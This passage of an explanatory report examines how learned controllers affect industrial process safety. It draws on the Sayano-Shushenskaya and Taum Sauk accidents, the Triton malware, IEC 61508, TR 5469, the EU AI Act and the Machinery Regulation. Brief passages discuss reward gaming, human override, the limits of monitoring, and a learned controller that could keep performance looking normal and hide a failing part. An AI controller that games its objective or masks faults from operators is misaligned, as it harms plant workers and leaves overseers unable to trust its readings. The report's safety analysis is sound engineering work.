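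The control system's programming evidently allowed it to run a turbine in the zone if the grid needed the power. According to Power Magazine, the staff did not object. It is less clear whether any vibration readings reached the control system. The plant had fitted Unit 2 with a working vibration monitor that year, but nobody had formally accepted it for continuous use, and even the operators weren't allowed to rely on it.

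A rule against running in the zone need not have cost the grid much. The plant was producing 4,100 MW when the bolts broke. Eight turbines could have supplied that without Unit 2, with six at 600 MW and two at 250 MW. If all eight had stayed within their permitted ranges, their total could have moved anywhere between

6 × 570 = 3,420 MW and 6 × 640 + 2 × 265 = 4,370 MW

without a single turbine crossing the zone. Larger swings in demand would have forced some crossings, which the software could have counted and rationed, as a plant can ration the movements of a valve that wears out. This assumes that the other eight turbines were fit to run at those outputs, but the calculation itself was well within the reach of a conventional program in 2009.

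Load control only partly explains the failure. Five other turbines were also following demand that night, and the plant's other units had vibrated by no more than 200 micrometres over the preceding months. Unit 2 had run for a long time above 600 micrometres and reached 840, when the permitted maximum was 160. Fatigue cracks covered an average of 65% of the cross-section of its bolts, and some bolts appear to have had no nuts. Repairs early in the year had not fixed the vibration. The Investigative Committee of Russia charged the plant's director, its chief engineer and five other staff over their failure to act on it.

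Accounts differ on why Unit 2 was running. Power Magazine reports that dispatchers thought it was the most reliable unit because it had recently been serviced. *The Dam Buck Stops Nowhere*, a column in The Moscow Times, says the plant had been trying not to use it.

The engineering cause is also in some dispute. Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity* says that Rostekhnadzor, the Russian industrial safety agency that ran the official investigation, found faults in design, operation and repair. But Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* quotes the official report as saying that "multiple additional variable loads" on the turbine were to blame, and adds that nobody has established what these loads were or where they came from. IAHR (2020), an international association of water engineers, notes that Rostekhnadzor's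 conclusion about the bolts was tentative and didn't explain why the other turbines failed. A writer in Water Power Magazine suggests instead that the gates feeding the turbines closed too fast, but admits this is speculative. If he is right, the fault would still lie in ordinary control equipment that was set wrongly for the plant.

According to the official account, the damage to the turbine was partly a side effect of an incomplete objective. The control system was designed to supply the power the grid needed, without accounting for wear on the bolts. The plant's engineers knew about this harm, unlike a drain that a HAZOP team overlooks. They had marked the range that caused it and had an instrument to measure it, so they only had to put the limit into the software. Still, a turbine with sound bolts would probably have survived the night, so better maintenance might have prevented the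 accident even with the same objective.

A vibration trip set at 160 micrometres would have stopped Unit 2 at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant weeks earlier, regardless of the cause of the vibration, and the technology for it was already installed. Better emergency equipment would have saved lives even after the bolts broke. Only one turbine's gates closed automatically. With the power out, five men smashed the doors of a locked control room and closed the rest by hand in the dark, which took until 9:30. In Interfax's *Watchdog to sum up results of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP disaster inquiry Sept 17*, Rostekhnadzor's chief blames operational shortcomings and safety mechanisms that failed to activate, and says that Unit 2 had no back-up power. More than 100 people were working in the hall that morning instead of the usual dozen.

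### Pumping past the top of the wall at Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water up to a reservoir on a flattened mountaintop, often at night, and letting it run back down through turbines when people need electricity. No river feeds the reservoir, and it was built without a spillway, so the only protection against overflow was to stop the pumps in time. A conventional program did this by comparing the water level with fixed settings. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the report of an independent panel appointed by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains why the program failed to stop the pumps in time on 14 December 2005.

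In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced the level sensors. To avoid piercing the new liner with bolts, it fixed the pipe that held the sensors to two steel cables secured only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. The currents from the pumps then bent the pipe sideways, which pulled the sensors upwards because they hung on cables from a fixed point on the wall. The level readings were based on the pressure of the water above the sensors, so they were too low once the sensors had risen.

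On 27 September 2005, two staff members parked a vehicle beside the reservoir wall, climbed on top and found the water within ten centimetres of the edge. Back at the plant, one of the three sensors was reading about 30 cm higher than the other two, so they removed it from the average and added 12 cm to the average of the remaining two. Since the water was higher than the display had shown, they may have removed the most accurate sensor. The remaining two shared a loose pipe, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

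By 7 October they had also seen that the pipe had moved. They lowered the automatic stop for the last pump by 60 cm "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal message. The plant's superintendent warned at least ten colleagues that the faulty gauges could cause an overflow, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems*. A vice president who received the warning later said that he and other managers had thought temporary fixes were enough.

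They would have been enough if the error had stayed the same size. On the evening of 13 December, with both pumps running, the displayed level stood still for twelve minutes while the real level should have risen about 60 cm. The panel's best explanation is that the sensors were rising as fast as the water. At 4:39 the next morning the program stopped one pump. At 5:15 an operator stopped the other by hand, just before the automatic setting, and by then the reservoir was already overflowing. Measured from the lowest point of the wall, the heights were roughly these:

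| Level | Height relative to the wall's lowest point |
|---|---|
| Higher backup probe | 21 cm above |
| Lower backup probe | 12 cm above |
| Actual peak of the water, by the panel's estimates | 12 to 20 cm above |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 91 cm below |
| Displayed level at 5:15 | 100 cm below |

The two backup probes sensibly worked on a different principle from the main sensors, completing an electrical circuit when water touched them, and they passed tests before and after the accident. But both had to be wet for a full minute to stop the pumps, and water went over the wall first because 33 of its panels were lower than the higher probe. The rock under the wall had settled unevenly over the years, by 30 to 60 cm, and the people who placed the probes apparently didn't know how low the wall had sunk in places.

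The resulting breach was about 220 metres wide at the top, and the reservoir emptied through it in about 25 minutes. The flood swept through a state park and injured a family, as the Southeast Missourian's *PSC* reports.

The pump program ran as written, so the main failure was one of robustness. Several simple checks could have exposed it. The pipe between the reservoir and the power station had a pressure gauge, which was less precise and could be used for this purpose only when the water was still. On the morning of 13 December, with the pumps off, it showed a level 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir sensors did, although the two had almost agreed the previous winter. A program could also have compared the displayed rise with the rise expected from two pumps and raised an alarm during those twelve minutes. The storage tank's safety filter is vulnerable in the same way to a sensor that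 reads low.

The backup gave better protection when it was new, in November 2004. Its higher probe then sat about 24 cm below the lowest point of the wall, and either probe could stop the pumps. With one pump running, the water rose about 2 cm a minute, so a probe at that height would have left about twelve minutes to stop the pump before water overflowed the wall. The reason the probes were later raised remains uncertain. One message suggests that staff wanted to avoid false trips caused by waves. Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* cites a report that they did it to keep the plant running at full capacity, whereas Hendron and colleagues found no document or witness that explained the change.

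Independent wiring doesn't protect a plant from a mistake that people make about both the main controls and the backup. Here, both depended on somebody knowing the height of the wall. AmerenUE normally filled the reservoir to within 30 cm of the wall's lowest point, using sensors with a range of about 72 metres, so an error of less than half a percent of that range could use up the margin. The panel thought the reservoir should have had a wider margin and a spillway large enough to carry the flow from both pumps. Such a spillway would have prevented the disaster even if every instrument had failed.

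A more intelligent controller probably wouldn't have changed the outcome unless it also had more authority. The staff had understood the problem and written it down two months beforehand. A language model that read their messages might have reached the same conclusion as the superintendent, but somebody would still have had to decide whether to stop pumping.

### Malware in a safety system

At the petrochemical plant, the attackers targeted the safety instrumented system. The FBI says they used Triton malware against the plant's safety controllers in June 2017 and again in August. The August attempt failed. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that a check on the controllers' code did not pass, the system shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

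Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* presents the shutdown as a success, reporting that the safety system "behaved as it was supposed to" and attributing the breach to multiple security lapses. That reads much like the equipment maker's view, but it is partly fair, since a system that stops the plant when something is wrong with its own code is well designed. However, Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which otherwise gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. If the malware had been better written, the plant might have kept running without the protection its operators believed it had.

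Triton is poor evidence on whether a controller needs intelligence to cause harm, because intelligent people planned the attack. It is relevant to the argument that an owner can install almost any learned controller as long as there is a separate trip behind it. The earlier estimate of one accident a century on the reactor tank assumes that the trip and the controller fail independently, which doesn't hold if someone can alter both and make them fail together.

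Learned controllers also tend to add new network connections. Google's cooling system, for example, received its settings from the cloud. Such a connection doesn't have to reach the safety system, but somebody has to check that it doesn't, and check again after each change to the network. In 2017, plants could already keep safety controllers on a separate network and require a person on site before anyone could change the safety program. Some protective devices, such as spring-loaded relief valves, have no program to change. The spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, and malware can't alter the spring, though a relief valve can't deal with every hazard. A separate safety layer is still useful, since it stopped the process at this plant, though partly by luck.

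### What three chosen cases can establish

These cases are famous because they went wrong. Many other reservoirs with equally simple controls may have run for decades without trouble, and nobody investigates those. Without knowing how many there were and how long they ran, no one can calculate an accident rate from Taum Sauk or say whether a learned controller would do better or worse. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because managers at a large company get many messages about faulty gauges, and most of those faults don't cause a flood.

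One good example is enough to show that a controller can do serious harm without being intelligent, so no accident rate is needed. The Taum Sauk overflow is the better example because its cause is well established and the program central to it did little more than compare a number with a setting. Sayano-Shushenskaya was far deadlier, but doubts about what shook the turbine make it weaker evidence about the control system.

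Investigations can also show what determines the severity of an accident. According to Hendron and colleagues, in the mid-1960s only one pumped-storage plant besides Taum Sauk had an upper reservoir without a spillway, at Cabin Creek in Colorado. Its operators also pumped in too much water, but the dam held, in large part because its builders had used clean, well-compacted rock with a gentler slope. Taum Sauk's wall stood on loosely dumped rock with a good deal of sand and finer material in it. Overfilling led to disaster only at Taum Sauk, though two plants are far too few for a statistical conclusion.

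These accidents can also reasonably be blamed on bad management. Missouri's utility regulator blamed Ameren's management for Taum Sauk, and Rostekhnadzor accused six senior officials of negligence. Better managers might have prevented both accidents without any new theory of control. But learned controllers will depend on the same kinds of sensors and bolts, and some of the managers responsible for them will be no better. A controller that learns to compensate for a slowly failing part could even keep performance looking normal for longer, giving managers less reason to inspect the equipment.

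An official investigation that named a learned controller as a cause would be more direct evidence. A lack of such reports, on the other hand, even a complete lack, would do little to show that these controllers are safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 plants have each run one for three years, and that half of all accidents become public. If each controller causes an accident once in 100 years on average, the chance of seeing no report at all is

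e^(−0.5 × 150/100) ≈ 47%

If each controller causes an accident only once in 1,100 years, the chance of seeing no accidents is about 93%. An accident-free record would therefore be only about twice as likely with these controllers as with ones that are eleven times as risky, so it is weak evidence of the lower risk.

Half may also be too optimistic, because companies have reasons to settle small accidents privately, and a report that blames "the control system" or "operator error" may omit that the software had learned its behaviour. Evidence goes missing even after the largest accidents. An employee removed the probes at Taum Sauk on the day of the collapse, though the state's investigators did not think it was deliberate tampering. Rostekhnadzor's report on Sayano-Shushenskaya later disappeared from the agency's website. Learned software is even easier to lose, because retraining can overwrite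 the version that was running at the time. An owner who retrains a controller every day, as Luo and colleagues did, should keep each day's version, the readings it received and the commands it sent on a computer that the controller can't overwrite.

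## What standards, regulators and laws require

In most countries, an owner can choose whether to keep old versions of a learned controller. In the European Union, similar record-keeping becomes legally required for some machines in January 2027. Many other precautions appear only in standards and official advice, which an owner can ignore unless a contract, regulator or court makes them binding.

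IEC 61508 is the general standard for protective equipment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on combining such equipment with AI. Standards committees are preparing its successor, TS 22440. The joint principles CISA and its partners published in December 2025 are advice to plant owners, while the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation are laws.

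| Text | Binding? | Who has to comply | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | Anyone who claims to meet it | 2010 edition now; new edition expected in 2027 |
| TR 5469 | No, guidance only | Nobody | Published January 2024 |
| TS 22440 | Will contain requirements, but voluntary ones | Anyone who claims to meet it | Still in preparation |
| Joint principles | No | Nobody | Published December 2025 |
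| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, in the EU | Mainly providers of AI systems, with fewer duties for users | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, in the EU | Mainly manufacturers | 20 January 2027 |

The voluntary texts are also a kind of evidence, because they record what experienced engineers could agree on. But nobody had accident rates for learned controllers, so the engineers had to rely on judgement.

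### AI at each safety integrity level

IEC 61508 grades software techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition rates AI "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. An engineer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" by justifying it and getting the safety assessor to agree. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, though engineers have often read it as covering all AI.

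The tank's trip fails one time in a hundred, which puts it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. It is therefore borderline whether the standard leaves room for a learned replacement.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1 (general requirements) of the new edition. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

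The drafts of this edition use three technology classes from TR 5469. Engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety standards. A short decision tree would be class I even if a computer learned it from data, because someone can read every branch. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that supply the missing evidence. For class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods.

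A neural network's class may depend on its size and use. A network with four inputs at 100 levels each has 100 million input combinations, which a computer could check in about 28 hours at 1,000 a second. If engineers can also limit how much the output changes between neighbouring points, they have a reasonable case for class II. A network that reads thousands of sensors has far too many combinations to check this way.

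In the draft of Part 1 that the British standards body BSI published for comment, the standard applies directly to class I, and to class II together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. That draft doesn't mention class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. BSI's draft scope for Part 3, which covers software, lists class III without any such condition. The final text needs to resolve this difference, because otherwise a developer could cite whichever part was more convenient.

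The treatment of class II also depends on TS 22440 being ready. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments in April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer some developers to requirements that aren't yet final.

In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultant in the field doubts that the subject is mature. He expects it to be ready at about the same time as an AI app that reliably tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also points out that nobody has settled how much statistical testing is enough.

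### The tank controller as optimiser and as trip

TR 5469 separately sorts AI by its role, using what it calls usage levels. The same neural network can have a different level in a different job:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety function | A learned trip decides when to cut the feed |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for drift in the trip's thermometer |
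| B1 and B2 | Helps to develop the safety function, with or without automated decisions | A tool writes or tests the trip's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser chooses the temperature setpoint |
| D | Is outside it and separate enough to have no effect | A model forecasts next month's energy bill |

The optimiser belongs at level C because it can make the plant need the trip more often. In the earlier example, a learned controller that drove the tank to its trip point once a year made accidents about eleven times as frequent. To restore the old rate without changing the controller, the owner would need a trip that failed less than once in 1,100 demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. An optimiser that saves a little energy could therefore require a much better trip, and narrowing the range of setpoints would usually be cheaper.

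If the same network were used as a trip, it would be at level A1. Its developers would need the extra evidence that TS 22440 is meant to define if it belonged to class II, and would have no accepted way to show that it was safe if it belonged to class III.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469's description of AI doesn't fit adaptive controllers. In TR 5469, a model contains knowledge and an algorithm uses it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm is mostly conventional software, so engineers can often check it with existing methods. Ladkin's counterexample is a NASA system for aircraft that had lost their normal controls. A neural network translated the pilot's ordinary commands into engine thrust and kept learning in flight. It produced commands instead of predictions, and each command changed the readings it received next.

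His objection is correct but doesn't apply to every industrial controller. Google's cooling software, in which conventional rules choose between learned predictions, fits the description in TR 5469 well. The description doesn't fit a learned policy that moves the coolant valve directly. The policy's developers also have to analyse the loop it forms with the tank, where problems like bursting arise.

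The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted TR 5469 unchanged as a national standard. Ladkin notes that courts treat international standards documents as a guide to good practice, even when they contain only advice. So an owner who ignores TR 5469 breaks no rule, but may have to explain that decision after an accident.

### Official advice and the operator's time

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human in the loop approves its actions or can intervene. Owners should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should set performance and safety thresholds for switching. Before adopting AI, they should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

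The document acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards mostly suit office IT. In its worked example, a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The example omits the risk that the AI could miss a real fault and let the generator fail, which seems at least as serious.

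Human review can only work if the operator has enough time. Suppose an alarm on the tank sounds at 477 K. The operator needs one minute to notice it and two to find the cause, and extra coolant takes another minute to have an effect. The temperature can rise by three degrees in those four minutes without exceeding the limit, so the operator can cope with

3 K ÷ 4 minutes = 0.75 K per minute

If the tank heats at 1 K per minute, it passes 480 K one minute before the operator's action takes effect. The agencies warn that trouble with an active AI system can escalate before operators become aware of it. An owner who wants to rely on human review should therefore limit the controller so that its worst credible mistake heats the tank more slowly than 0.75 K per minute. Mistakes that could heat the tank faster than this need an automatic check.

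Whether an operator can properly check each decision also depends on how many there are. A controller that adjusts a valve once a minute makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take four hours, and most of the checks would probably become a formality. An optimiser that proposes a new setpoint every two hours makes only four decisions a shift, so someone can examine each one properly.

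The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks a tank every hour and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, while the tank has two real faults a year. The monitor would give about 88 false alarms a year and at most two real ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 98% of the time but would miss both faults.

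Ladkin writes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of this kind of supervision for decades, and gives examples from road vehicles. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, the company had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Uber's own system didn't brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. A plant that bypassed a conventional trip because someone was watching the AI would be taking a similar risk.

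People are more useful where they have time to think, such as when setting the permitted range before the controller starts. The agencies also recommend training staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses, and to keep their manual skills. This would help with a problem that develops slowly, such as a stirrer that vibrates a little more each week.

### When the AI Act treats a controller as high-risk

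The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it applies to a learned optimiser but generally not to a PID loop that an engineer wrote. High-risk status depends on what the system does in the plant, so the same high-risk requirements apply to a small neural network and a general-purpose model if they do the same protective job.

Under the EU AI Act, a controller can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

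The second half of that definition could cover almost any controller on a hazardous process. For infrastructure, however, the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. On that reading, the high-risk duties would apply to a learned system that monitors a waterworks' pumps but might not apply to one that runs them, even though an error in the pump controller could burst a main.

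A chemical plant isn't on the list of infrastructure, so the status of the tank's controller depends on product law. An optimiser that only moves the setpoint within a safe range is probably not high-risk. A learned trip could be high-risk, because EU law on pressure equipment treats devices that keep a vessel within its limits as safety accessories and usually requires an outside body to assess them.

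Three articles contain most of the duties relevant to control:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice odd behaviour, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
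- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must cope with errors and faults, possibly by means of a backup. If it keeps learning, its developers must prevent its own outputs from distorting what it learns next.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, and an owner that builds a controller for its own plant counts as a provider. An owner that buys the controller must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

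Article 14 requires that the system can be halted in a safe state. On the tank, a stop button that only freezes the valve might not be enough, because the reaction may still need cooling and stirring after the software stops.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Developers should therefore check the current annexes to see whether the duties apply to their system and, if so, from which date.

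The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore probably allows more controllers to enter service without meeting these requirements, and some could stay in use for decades.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must also include in their risk assessment any hazards they can foresee arising as the behaviour evolves after the sale.

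A self-evolving machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Records of safety-related decisions must remain available for a year, and a log of the safety software's versions for five years. If a safety system were retrained every day, its log would contain more than 1,800 versions.

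The Regulation doesn't clearly define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that a manufacturer trained once and then froze. A frozen network can't learn new behaviour, but its outputs can still become wrong as the tank's heat transfer worsens. An owner should want the same checks whether or not the network keeps learning.

Many industrial controllers fall outside the Regulation, which covers machines with a drive and moving parts. It probably applies to the stirrer in a reaction tank but not to the reaction itself. A machine sold before January 2027 stays under the old rules unless someone modifies it substantially, which could include adding a learned controller that creates a new hazard. A learned optimiser with no safety function doesn't need the Regulation's outside assessment.

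Older safety laws already apply to many of these plants, whether or not their controllers use AI. Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. In the United States, the federal rule on process safety management requires plants with large enough quantities of certain dangerous chemicals to carry out a hazard analysis, for which HAZOP is one accepted method, and to have written procedures for managing changes to technology and equipment. Installing a learned controller on a hazardous reactor would normally be such a change.

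### Building a safety argument for a learned controller

A developer who has to show that a controller is safe can write an assurance case, which states a claim, such as "the controller keeps the tank below 480 K in these conditions", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS, an existing method for building assurance cases, to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, is a research proposal and has no legal force.

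The process has six stages. Developers first set safety requirements for the whole system, then turn them into requirements for the learned part. They plan the training and tests, train the controller, verify it and deploy it in the full system. If the controller fails a requirement, they go back to an earlier stage. Each stage adds evidence to the safety argument.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. A HAZOP found that spending about 20 time steps or more in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, so one requirement limits the vehicle to 20. Another is that, in at least 60% of missions, it must reach its destination before its energy runs out. A third is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably allows a collision in up to one mission in ten, but the wording is unclear, and every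 later stage depends on it. With the same allowance, a tank running one batch a day could overheat about once every ten days, so a plant owner should copy the method but choose much stricter numbers.

The planning stage differs most from ordinary machine learning. Developers who train a model to recognise images can inspect the images beforehand, but in reinforcement learning the simulator creates much of the data as the controller acts. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply four tests for training data to the simulator:

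| Test | What it could mean on the tank |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The simulated thermometer is in the same place as the real one |
| Accuracy | The simulated reaction heats up as fast as the real one |
| Balance | Training returns often enough to rare conditions |
| Completeness | Some runs include a stirrer that has lost its blades |

An independent team writes the verification plan, so the engineers who trained the controller don't choose its final tests. At Darmstadt, reviewers using AMLAS-RL might have asked for evidence that the simulator predicted both the heating network's supply temperatures and its total energy use.

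The method assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct. If the HAZOP team missed a drain between two tanks, the developers could complete all six stages and still have a controller that floods the second tank.

General-purpose robot models are even further from meeting industrial requirements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models that can handle objects and that developers can adapt to different tasks or robots. Its 149 criteria covered areas such as safety, response time and integration with other equipment. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to be strong in a few areas and weak in others.

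Kube and colleagues used language models to help make the 48,276 individual judgements and checked the process against experts. Their conservative procedure may have marked down models whose developers had published few details. Robots that pick up parts also differ from systems that control reactors. Still, the survey gives an owner little reason to expect a more general model to come with industrial safety built in.

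### Which of the five properties the rules cover

The three main texts on AI control cover the properties unevenly:

| Property | CISA and partners | AI Act, high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | Add the AI's new failure states to safety procedures | Manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights | Stay within the defined task and movement space |
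| Robustness | Watch for drift and set safe operating bounds | Cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies | Faults must not lead to hazards |
| Safe exploration | Test away from production first | Control feedback in systems that keep learning | No hazardous rule changes during learning |
| Not gaming the objective | Check outputs against other sensors | Not explicit | Not explicit |
| Handing over on command | Return to conventional or manual control | Allow override and a halt in a safe state | Allow correction at all times |

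TR 5469 fills some of the gaps. It discusses reward gaming and safe exploration, though only as advice. The contents list from Standards Australia also shows several sections on robustness, covering robust learning, redundancy and diverse designs.

Preventing side effects depends mainly on hazard analysis. The Machinery Regulation's rule about the defined task wouldn't stop the first tank's controller from taking the second tank's cooling water, because that controller is doing its defined task with a valve that stays within its normal travel. Someone has to identify the shared water supply as a hazard before any of these rules leads to a limit on the flow.

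ISO (2021) takes the same approach in its guidance on machine learning in machinery. The guidance explains how to include a learned system in a risk assessment, but it applies only to systems designed to act within specific limits. This is sensible for a narrow controller, since engineers can list its outputs and ask what each could do. But it leaves unforeseen harms to the general duty to monitor the system.

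The texts also cover different harms. Article 9 of the AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights but not the environment, so warm water discharged into a river might not fall under it unless it endangered people. BSI's draft of IEC 61508 includes environmental harm. An owner who prepared only for the AI Act could therefore overlook a harm that a functional safety engineer would look for, although environmental permits may also limit the discharge.

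### Too strict or too vague

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) argues that existing functional safety rules had kept AI out of uses that could make infrastructure more sustainable, and that the AI Act might allow these uses. Strict rules can reduce safety as well as efficiency. A learned monitor might warn the owner several minutes before the tank reached its trip point, having recognised from the pattern of temperatures and motor torque that the stirrer had lost its blades. The owner loses that warning if certification rules keep the monitor out of the plant.

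Some of the strictness comes from reading the standards too broadly. A draft amendment to a European railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, would add a reminder that the table discouraging AI mainly concerns the design of safety functions, along with examples of AI in areas that aren't critical to safety. TR 5469 also allows for an AI optimiser at level C, and for an AI monitor that only advises.

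An owner could let a learned monitor trip the tank, provided that it couldn't block or delay the conventional trip. If the conventional trip missed one emergency in 100 and the monitor caught half of those, the two together would miss one in 200. The owner should still claim only the original figure until there was good evidence for the better one. The main drawback would be needless trips. These could also create a hazard if the shutdown itself were risky, so both systems would need the same carefully designed shutdown sequence.

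The complaint that the rules are too vague is more convincing. A SIL sets a numerical target, whereas Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. CISA and its partners recommend thresholds for abandoning AI control but don't suggest any values. European committees were supposed to turn the AI Act's general duties into detailed standards, but they were late, which was a main reason for the Omnibus delay. Until those standards exist, two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same controller.

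Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because no general law could give the right temperature limit for every tank. A rule can still require the owner to state the limit, the conditions in which the controller must respect it, the acceptable failure rate and the tests that support it. The deployment contract in Jang and colleagues' simulations specified most of these before testing began. A plant owner can already ask a supplier for this information and refuse to connect the controller without it.
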